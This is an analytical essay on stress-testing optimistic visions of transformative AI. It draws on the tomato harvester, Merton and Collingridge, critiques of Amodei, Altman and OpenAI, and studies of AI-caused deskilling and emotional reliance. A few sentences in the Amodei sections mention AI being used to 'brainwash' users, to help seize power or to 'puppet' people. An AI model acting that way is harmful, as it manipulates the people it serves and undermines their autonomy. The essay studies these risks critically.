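# How to stress-test optimistic visions of transformative AI for harmful consequences

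## What does it mean to stress-test an optimistic vision of AI?

Stress-testing an optimistic vision of AI means looking for the conditions under which it would fail or do harm, much as engineers load a structure until it breaks and regulators ask whether a bank would survive a severe recession. An optimistic vision is a published account of a good future with advanced AI, offered as a goal, a forecast or both. Heads of AI companies, investors and researchers have written many of them, with promises that range from cured diseases to widespread wealth. A stress test has to show how harm would come about and what would have to be true for that to happen, but it doesn't have to show that harm is likely.

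Most of these visions concern transformative AI, a term from the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which any of three developments would satisfy. AI could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then transforms society. It could do the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could cause a change of that size by itself. None of these requires "artificial general intelligence", a machine that could perform any intellectual task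 a person can, so "transformative AI" is the broader term.

Karnofsky's list includes surveillance and weapons because "transformative" describes the size of a change, not whether it is good. Readers tend to underestimate the size. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change around the Black Death or the two world wars. A transition on that scale would change the rest of society too, so an author who promises one is also implying different jobs, schools and governments, even if the text never mentions them.

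### Three questions that critics often mix

Arguments about optimistic visions of AI tend to mix three questions: whether anyone can build the technology, whether people will use it as promised, and what follows if they do. If the promise is that AI will cure most diseases, a critic who doubts that AI can find the cures is disputing feasibility. Another, who expects companies to sell the cures only to the rich, is disputing use. A third accepts that everyone will get the cures but asks about the consequences, such as how living much longer would affect pensions, inheritance and the turnover of political leaders.

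People often offer an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes discussions of machines far more capable than people in which someone objects that today's language models cannot do some particular task. He compares this to refuting a claim about rockets with facts about bicycles. Some people also conclude that advanced AI will be safe once they have convinced themselves that it will not escape human control. Nielsen replies that an entirely obedient system could still do great damage because of the power it gives to whoever directs it.

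Even a writer who sets out to discuss consequences can return to the question of feasibility. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy if it works as intended, even while it makes people materially better off. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, also remarks that AI has so far been very expensive and delivered "middling results". The argument about democracy doesn't depend on this remark about feasibility, so a reader who found the remark out of date would have no reason to drop the argument.

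To test consequences, we assume for the sake of argument that the technology exists and that people use it as its advocates hope. Feasibility matters only where a consequence depends on it. The effect on wages, for instance, depends heavily on whether AI can do a job cheaply or only at great expense.

### The tomato harvester

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, describes a well-known case of harm from a technology that worked. University of California researchers developed a machine that harvests canning tomatoes in a single pass, whereas crews of pickers had previously walked each field three or four times. The machine cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it. Plant breeders developed tougher (and, in Winner's account, less tasty) tomatoes that could survive the shaking, and the new method cut harvesting costs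 by about five to seven dollars a ton.

The lower cost is a first-order effect, a direct result of using the machine. So is the drop in the number of pickers that a field needs. A second-order effect is a consequence of a consequence; Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp (1969), in *Second-order consequences*, were already applying the phrase to technology in the 1960s. In the tomato fields the second-order effects came from the price of the machine, which Winner puts at more than $50,000. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, explain why that matters. A farmer who wants to maximize profit buys a machine only if its yearly running cost, plus a yearly share of the up-front cost, comes to less than the old method costs. In simplified form, let F be the yearly share of the up-front cost, s the saving on each ton before that share, and Q the number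 of tons the farm harvests. Buying pays only if

s × Q > F, or equivalently Q > F / s.

A small farm that falls below the threshold keeps its old costs, while larger competitors that clear it easily can sell for less. Charlton and colleagues say this is why fewer farms grew processing tomatoes after the harvester arrived. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while tonnage rose substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

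A failure mode is a specific way a plan or system goes wrong, including the cause and the effect. Here the cause is a machine that lowers costs only for farms above a certain size, and the effect is that smaller farms disappear. The harm came about because the harvester worked well, and Winner did not think that anyone had plotted against small growers.

The evidence is firmer for the growers than for the jobs. Carlisle-Cummins, writing for the University of California, Davis, reports that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business in the first five years. Winner uses a different starting number and period, but both counts leave roughly 600 growers. The figure of 32,000 jobs is harder to interpret because it covers only losses. Canneries needed more workers as the harvest grew, and Charlton and colleagues call the overall effect on farm labor unknown.

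The harvester also had real benefits. *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (Schmitz and Seckler, 1970) estimated the gross social return on its research and development at around 1,000 percent, and found that the net return would still have been highly favorable if the displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. The pickers had no organization and demanded no compensation. Anyone who judged the harvester only by its total benefit would have been right, by that measure, to approve it, even though the losses fell on people whom, as Charlton and colleagues note, nobody compensated and in most cases nobody even identified.

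### Why people miss such effects

In a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton gave five general causes of unanticipated consequences. He added that such consequences may well be good.

Ignorance is the most obvious of them. Often nobody knows enough to foresee an effect, and finding out would often take more time and effort than people will give. According to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*, a farm workers' union asked a California Assembly committee for a moratorium on research into labor-replacing machines until someone had studied its social impact. James Kendrick, the University of California's vice-president for agricultural sciences, admitted to the committee that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying the impact of its research. William Friedland, a rural sociologist who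 wanted to examine a new lettuce harvester, called this approach "social sleepwalking".

Kendrick's explanation fits another of Merton's causes, immediate interest, in which people want the intended result so much that they do not consider the others. "Our primary mission is concern for the production of food and fiber," Kendrick told the committee. Merton's category of error includes the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again, even though conditions have changed. Someone who argues that AI will create as many jobs as it removes, because earlier machines did, runs this risk, as does someone who predicts the future of AI directly from what happened in the tomato fields.

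Basic values can have a similar effect. People sometimes act as their values require without regard for the consequences, which may then weaken those values. Merton, following Max Weber, gives the example of the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth that made self-denial harder to keep up. Faith in technical progress can work the same way. Winner observed that people who object to inventions like the harvester seem like opponents of progress, which makes it easy to leave their objections unexamined.

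The last cause, self-defeating prediction, differs from the others. A public forecast changes what people do, and so may prevent what it predicts. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had helped to spread labor organizations, which then slowed the developments Marx had predicted. People who run stress tests hope their warnings will have this effect, but it makes their work hard to evaluate. If people heed a warning and the harm doesn't happen, there is no harm to show that the warning was right.

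Merton wrote about people who act, but Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that the institutions that could check them also have blind spots. Some designers never assess the impact of what they design, and buyers may ignore effects that fall on others. Courts mostly react to obvious wrongs after the fact, while legislators and officials often want evidence of harm before they act.

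### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that a society that waits for evidence of a technology's harms often cannot change course once the evidence comes in. People can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or leaded gasoline. By the time these problems were obvious, decades later, they were very hard to do anything about.

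An established technology is hard to control because other technologies and political interests come to depend on it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, stresses that changing one established technology means changing many others that rely on it. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that a successful technology gains political constituencies with an interest in keeping it. On both accounts, success makes a technology harder to control, whereas one that disappoints its users is easy to abandon.

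Collingridge concluded that people should give up on predicting effects and instead make decisions that are cheap to correct, for example by keeping several technical options open. Croy argued that some prediction is unavoidable, because the ability to correct mistakes costs money and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of which mistakes are coming and how bad they will be. More hopefully, Croy added that prediction comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the car. Genus and Stirling write that even where nobody yet has working knowledge of a particular technology, knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes. The harvester can provide at most this kind of knowledge about AI. It can't be used to predict what AI will do to employment, but it does give a reason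 to ask, of any AI system with a high fixed cost, who will be too small to afford it.

### The parts of a vision that can be tested

People have to break a vision into its parts before they can test it. A small, old example is the philosopher Patrick Suppes's vision of computer tutoring. Croy recounts that in 1979 Suppes predicted that by 2020 or shortly afterward, students would learn through intimate dialogue with a sophisticated computer tutor, much as Socrates had thought desirable.

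The promise is the outcome that people could observe if the vision came true. "Every student will have a personal tutor and will learn more than in an ordinary class" is specific enough to check later, whereas "AI will transform education" is too vague to test.

The mechanism is the series of steps that leads from the technology to the promise. For computer tutors, it rests on research by Bloom, which Croy cites. Bloom found that students with their own tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in ordinary classes of thirty. If scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student did better than about 98 percent of students in those classes. Schools could never afford a human tutor for each child, so a computer would provide the same tutoring cheaply.

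Some of the assumptions behind these steps are critical, meaning that the promised outcome would not happen if they failed. Suppes's vision could still be realized if the tutors became good at teaching mathematics before they became good at teaching history, but not if students learned much less from a machine than from a person, or let the machine do their exercises for them. Checking only for failed assumptions would miss the kind of harm Winner described in the tomato fields, where the assumptions held. Stress-testing therefore also means asking what else each step causes when it succeeds. If computer tutors teach well, for example, a school board may see less reason to employ teachers, and the school then loses whatever else those teachers did.

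Many of the people affected do not appear in the vision. Suppes wrote about students, but the change would also affect teachers, parents and the towns where schools are large employers. It helps to list such groups early, while they can still object or bargain, a chance the tomato pickers never had.

Finally, a stress test has to compare the vision with what would happen otherwise. Computer tutors look impressive compared with a class of thirty, but less so compared with the human tutoring that the same money might buy. The harvester's record also depends on the alternative. Carlisle-Cummins repeats an account in which the machine saved an industry that would almost certainly have moved to Mexico once the braceros, the Mexican guest workers who had picked the crop, went home. If that is right, many of the growers and pickers would have lost their livelihoods anyway, and the machine caused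 only part of the loss. If growers could instead have stayed in business by paying higher wages, it caused much more. Counts of lost farms and jobs cannot settle which is true, so a tester has to state the alternative and defend it separately.

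## What do the published visions promise, and what have critics found missing?

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes what the world might look like five to ten years after very capable AI arrives, if everything goes right. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he had previously said far more about AI's risks than its benefits. He explained that market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do about them. He also thought that a company praising its own technology sounds like a propagandist, and he disliked hearing executives talk about the future like prophets.

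Amodei published the essay anyway because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they also needed something to fight for. He added that a concrete vision advances discussion more than a hedged, abstract one, even if most of its details turn out wrong. He hoped a group of experts would write a better version. In *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, written for Arena Magazine in January 2025, AI policy writer Dean Ball complained about vague phrases like "helping with climate change" and praised Amodei for doing better. Séb Krier defended optimists on different grounds in July 2026, arguing that fatalism about people losing power to AI is as easy to produce as optimism. If so, the pessimistic accounts need testing too.

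### Amodei's five areas

The essay assumes "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer and work on its own for days or weeks. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve.

Amodei's method comes from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and more intelligence likewise does little for a task that something else is holding up. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, unpredictable chaotic systems, the laws of physics, and "constraints from humans", such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time. His confidence in each area depends on which limits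 matter there, and is much higher for biology than for politics.

Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that AI could make them at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that 100 years would fit into one, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. The results he expects include prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious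 diseases, perhaps 95 percent less cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Clinical trials would slow this down, but he expects drugs that work very well to pass them quickly, as the COVID-19 vaccines did in nine months.

He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and predicts cures for most mental illness. He also expects everyday troubles such as anger or poor concentration to become treatable, and people to have experiences of beauty or deep calm more often. Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy, might be harder to cure.

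Amodei is less sure about economic development, where corruption and weak institutions are obstacles. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, with about $2,000 of output per person, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years of such growth multiplies output by about 6.2, which gives roughly $12,400 per person if the population stays the same. Five years gives only about $5,000. China's figure is around $13,000, so reaching it would take the full ten years and very little population growth.

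On peace and governance, he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy by itself, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, build up its AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. Democracies might then keep their advantage permanently, which he calls an "eternal 1991". He also hopes that AI could make courts more impartial and help people get the public services they are entitled to, though he admits these ideas are vague.

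Amodei discusses work and meaning last. He thinks people will find meaning in relationships and difficult projects even if AI could do everything better, but he finds income a harder question. He expects people to keep their jobs for a while by doing whatever AI does badly or expensively. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He mentions a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and an economy of AI systems that hands out resources to people, without settling on either. A review of the essay in Daily Maverick (2024) called this part "far too close to speculation". Amodei himself had said it was short for lack of clear answers.

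### Altman and OpenAI

*The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, gives fewer details but promises even more. Altman writes that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. He expects several processes to reinforce themselves, with AI speeding up research on AI, the money it earns paying for more datacenters, and robots eventually building more robots. As a result, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity.

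Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects the world to grow rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they never could before. He also expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. In his plan, developers first solve alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. They then make superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He mentions good governance only in a parenthesis, although the second step is impossible without it.

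OpenAI published some ideas for that governance in April 2026, which OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes. Governments would tax capital and AI-driven gains more as income from work changes, and a Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a share in the growth. Safety nets would expand automatically once disruption passed a set threshold. This last idea is close to a signpost, an observable measure fixed in advance that shows an assumption is failing. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would provide part of the fund's initial money and that OpenAI also wants trials of a 32-hour week. According to The Decoder, OpenAI would treat access to AI as fundamental to economic participation, like literacy or electricity.

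OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page announcing the paper, calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and reports more than 400 responses by June. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser on AI policy, told Fortune that OpenAI deserved credit for "putting this on paper", but that most of the proposals were not new (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026).

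The table lists each promise with its mechanism and a critical assumption. Some of these assumptions appear in the published visions, and the others follow from the mechanisms.

| Vision | Promise | Mechanism | Critical assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: biology | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10; lifespans of about 150 years | AI runs the research and makes key discoveries ten times as fast | Regulators and health systems can keep up |
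| Amodei: neuroscience | Cures for most mental illness | The same, plus ideas from the study of AI systems | Most mental illness has causes that treatment can reach |
| Amodei: development | Growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries | Better economic decisions and the spread of technology | Governments follow good advice, and automation leaves poor countries a way to grow |
| Amodei: peace and governance | A lasting lead for democracies | A coalition controls AI supplies and shares benefits with supporters | Rivals give in without a war, and the coalition stays democratic |
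| Amodei: work and meaning | Income and purpose without a need for human labor | A new economic system that nobody has designed yet | People adopt such a system while they can still demand it |
| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy | AI, datacenters and robots that help to build more of themselves | Developers solve alignment, and control stays widely spread |
| OpenAI | A share of the gains for everyone | Taxes on capital, a public fund and automatic safety nets | Governments are still able to tax the owners of AI |

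### The authors' interest

These visions come from people who run companies that sell AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that predictions of godlike machines serve such companies well. The predictions justify enormous valuations, make executives look like humanity's indispensable guardians, and present a choice as inevitable. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, according to O'Sullivan, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". O'Sullivan criticizes talk of superintelligence in general, and warnings of catastrophe more than promises. But the point about inevitability also applies to Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail it.

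In Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, Eryk Salvaggio compares OpenAI's proposals with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to undergo outside audits and report incidents. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster. OpenAI now proposes audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI, but it lobbied the governor to veto SB 1047, and he did. Salvaggio mentions a sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI objected mainly to regulation by a state. Even so, the company opposed measures much like its own when they were about to become law.

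A prediction can be true even if its author profits from it, but the claims that most need checking are those where what benefits the world would also benefit the author's company. The clearest case in Amodei's essay is the entente strategy, which calls for building AI quickly, close cooperation between AI companies and governments, and cutting off foreign competitors.

Amodei has since partly answered this objection. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) turns from the benefits of AI to its dangers and includes AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. He concedes that this is awkward for a chief executive to say, and warns that a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, suggests that his company does not only want to be left alone. In it, Amodei calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful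 models, based on American aviation safety rules, and for a government power to block their release.

Amodei still claims that AI is inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the idea of stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could enforce an agreement. O'Sullivan thinks that choices about funding and attention create this inevitability. Their disagreement depends on whether governments could verify and enforce a limit, which neither author examines in depth.

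### The people left out

Ball asks how average people, who do not follow AI and just want to live their lives, would contend with something more intelligent than they are. O'Sullivan is more specific, pointing to warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs and moderators who view violent material so that AI can learn to filter it. O'Sullivan wants the people a system affects to decide whether it is used at all. Citizen assemblies could rule on facial recognition, for example, and Indigenous organizations in Canada and New Zealand already treat data as a collective resource that nobody may use without collective consent. O'Sullivan also notes that forecasters have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. Like Butterick's remark about middling results, this point concerns feasibility, and the argument about who decides does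 not depend on it.

Amodei does discuss ordinary people who refuse to use AI, which he calls the "opt-out problem". The people least able to make good decisions might refuse the tools that would help them decide better, fall further behind, and end up as a "dystopian underclass". He rejects coercion, hopes that better scientific understanding will help, and expects the problem to fade. This treats refusal as a mistake, but some people may understand AI well and still not want to rely on a company for their judgment. Teaching them more science would not change their minds. OpenAI compares AI to literacy. If taking part in the economy comes to require AI as it now requires reading, people will be legally free to opt out, but doing so will ruin them.

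The later proposals offer ordinary people protection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a job at a lower salary. He also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. OpenAI comes closer to what O'Sullivan wants. It proposes formal input for workers on how employers use AI and representative ways for the public to influence AI's design, though input is still much less than the power to say no.

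Foreign governments are also missing, or at least passive. Ball asks how China and every other country would react to an open plan for lasting American dominance, and whether the attempt could start a war. Amodei's 2026 essays describe the coalition's side of the contest in more detail, enough that The Decoder titled its article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Members would share chips, deny them to adversaries and put countries that stay outside at a growing disadvantage. Amodei says little about how an adversary would respond.

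Amodei's own reasoning makes this gap more worrying. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he fears that powerful AI could find hidden nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches, so that nuclear weapons would no longer deter an attack. A government that expects the coalition to gain such abilities has a reason to act before it does, so the strategy's success would increase the danger of war.

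### The missing transitions

Most of Ball's essay is about how a country would get from its present institutions to the future Amodei describes. For instance, a drug made for a single patient does not fit a system of clinical trials that tests one drug on many people, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would need new rules. Amodei suggested that AI could help improve the trial system. Ball replies that AI will certainly generate ideas for reform, as people have for decades, but that the political will is lacking. Similarly, a brilliant weapon design is of little use to the military until the Pentagon's purchasing procedures allow someone to build it.

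Ball, who does not oppose AI, worries that slow institutions will hold back its benefits, and he would rather people build new institutions than manage risks endlessly. His objection is partly about the use of AI rather than its consequences. But it also matters for consequences, because an institution that speeds up enough to deliver the benefits may have to drop some of the checks that made it slow.

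In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and that AI will overload this system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments, and for accepting surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as a marker in the blood, that stand in for an outcome years away. He thinks visible evidence of AI's power and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. That is a political forecast, and he also worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

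The transition in work is harder. Altman cites the industrial revolution to argue that new jobs will replace those that vanish, but Merton's category of error should make us suspicious of that kind of precedent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why the precedent may not hold. When machines took over farming, people moved to factories and later to offices, because the machines could do only a small part of what people can do. AI may match nearly the whole range of human thinking, including what the new jobs would require. It also improves faster than people can retrain, and developers quickly fix the weaknesses that would have left some work for people. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

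Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Amodei doubts this would protect workers for long. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even a tiny cost of dealing with them could make them not worth hiring, and those who did find work might earn very little.

Amodei proposes better data on job losses, incentives for employers to keep staff, higher taxes on the winners and eventually long-term income support. He describes these measures as ways to "buy time", but what people should do with that time is still open. In June 2026 he wrote that meaning and purpose ultimately matter more than income, and that society as a whole has to work them out because policy cannot address them directly. The gap that Daily Maverick noticed in 2024 therefore remains.

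### When several promises come true at once

*Machines of Loving Grace* discusses the five areas one at a time. Amodei does point out some helpful connections between them, for example that better mental health should reduce support for authoritarian leaders. Harmful connections are easier to miss, because each promise looks fine on its own.

Amodei, for example, expects longer, healthier lives to put Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programs for older people, in a much better position, because there will be more people of working age for each retired person. That depends on healthy 90-year-olds having jobs, but later in the essay he considers a future in which most or all people have nothing to contribute to the economy. If both happened, there would be many more people to support and far fewer wages to tax. Rapid growth could still pay for these programs, but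 only if governments taxed the owners of AI, which is a more political assumption than a favorable ratio of workers to retirees.

Faster approval could also be risky for drugs meant to extend life. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan but not know within the decade that they had, since aging takes so long to observe. For the same reason, they might not know whether the drugs do harm after thirty years. If regulators accept surrogate endpoints for aging, as he later proposed, much of the population could be taking such drugs before anyone has seen their late effects. Amodei does say the field needs markers of aging that stay reliable when researchers target them, but even an excellent marker of aging can miss side effects unrelated to aging.

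The combination of automation and democracy is more serious, and Amodei has changed his account of it. In 2024 he discussed the two in separate sections, but *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If that need disappears, ordinary people lose their leverage and a small, very rich group could control government policy. Amodei compares today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which equaled about 2 percent of US output in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei expects AI to produce fortunes in the trillions.

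Amodei's remedies are taxation, philanthropy and companies that stay out of political alliances. The last two depend on the goodwill of the people who hold the money. The tax has to pass through the political system that their wealth is weakening, as does OpenAI's proposed tax on capital. A tax or a public fund would probably have a better chance if a country set it up while employers still need workers, but neither Amodei nor OpenAI gives a deadline for doing so.

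The entente strategy creates another conflict, because weapons and surveillance that defend a democracy against outside threats can also be turned on its citizens. Amodei has addressed this conflict more fully than the others. In January 2026 he called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, an "off switch" that courts or a legal panel could control, and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data from private companies. Critics may still doubt that governments will adopt these rules.

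The last part of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* covers indirect effects, the things that could go wrong because AI succeeds. Efforts to make people more intelligent might also make them less stable or hungrier for power. People might become addicted to AI, or let themselves be "puppeted" by a system that watches everything they do and tells them what to say, which could give them a good life without freedom or pride in what they achieve. Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI can help anticipate and prevent such problems. That could well work for the side effects of a new drug, but it makes less sense for someone who already asks an AI what to do at every moment, because it adds to that person's reliance on AI.

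## Can AI that works as promised leave people dependent on it?

A person or society is dependent on AI when it would be hard or impossible to stop relying on it. Dependence can take four forms. Someone who used to do a task well can lose the skill because AI does most of the work. A beginner who has AI from the start may never learn the skill. People can rely on AI emotionally, for company, comfort or personal decisions. And a society can become unable to run a service, such as cancer screening, without AI. Each form can result from choices that make sense to the people making them.

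### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who has often seen the marks turn out right has good reason to trust them, but may then search less actively. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance when they used such software.

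*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of four Polish centers by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the AI software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

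This is a correlation. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. For example, if the centers tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection. According to Rogelberg (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, had not expected the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

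Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. In their study, 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of procedures before they had the software, 39.5 percent with it, and 36.3 percent afterward. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the rates before and after the software did not differ significantly (odds ratio 1.03, 95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The six experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 percent throughout.

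The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. But the software never improved the detection rate of Norway's experienced doctors, so they may not have relied on it much. Doctors would have more reason to rely on AI that works as well as the optimistic visions promise, so the trial is less reassuring about such AI than about the software it used.

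### Never learning it

Beginners usually learn by doing tasks that an expert could do faster. If AI can do those tasks, using it is an obvious choice for a beginner, because employers and teachers ask for finished work and the beginner can't easily tell which struggles will be useful later.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with a randomized experiment at Anthropic. It asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. They completed two coding tasks, one group with an AI assistant and the other without, and then took a quiz. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent (p = 0.01). The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer who worked without AI did better than about 77 percent of those who used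 it.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill people need to check AI-written code.

Random assignment makes this a causal finding, though a narrow one. It covers one library and a quiz taken soon after the work, so the engineers might have caught up with more practice. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40 percent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were more curious or more able, not because asking questions protects learning.

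In an experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help if they asked for it, and then alone again. When help cost less, they asked for it more often, and those who had asked did worse once it was removed. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so some of them might have done worse anyway.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, made students who were building games more productive but harmed their understanding. To measure understanding, which a student can lack even when their game works, the researchers asked students to recall parts of their code, explain its purpose and predict how changing it would affect the game.

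Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It searched their practice records for a pattern that might indicate AI was doing the practice for them. Users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite competitions. These findings are also correlational. One explanation for the exception is that the competitions select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

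*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody yet knows whether such losses add up across a whole economy. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but they are small, and the vast usage records that AI companies hold don't show what users can do without AI. The experiments repeatedly find that AI improves immediate performance while later unassisted skill stays flat or falls, though the results vary widely with how the help is designed. How well a computer tutor like the one Suppes imagined works could therefore depend on whether it makes students do the exercises or does the exercises for them.

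### Emotional reliance

An AI companion is available at any hour and does not tire of listening. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports on an October 2026 poll for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. Among adults who had consulted AI about their personal lives or relationships, more than half said it had helped them more than the people close to them had. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes an 11-country survey in which most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. For someone with a problem at two in the morning, AI may well be the best option.

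Making that choice repeatedly could cause harm. A person who takes every problem to AI gives friends fewer chances to help, so the friendships may weaken, which would make AI more necessary. This is plausible, but surveys can't establish it.

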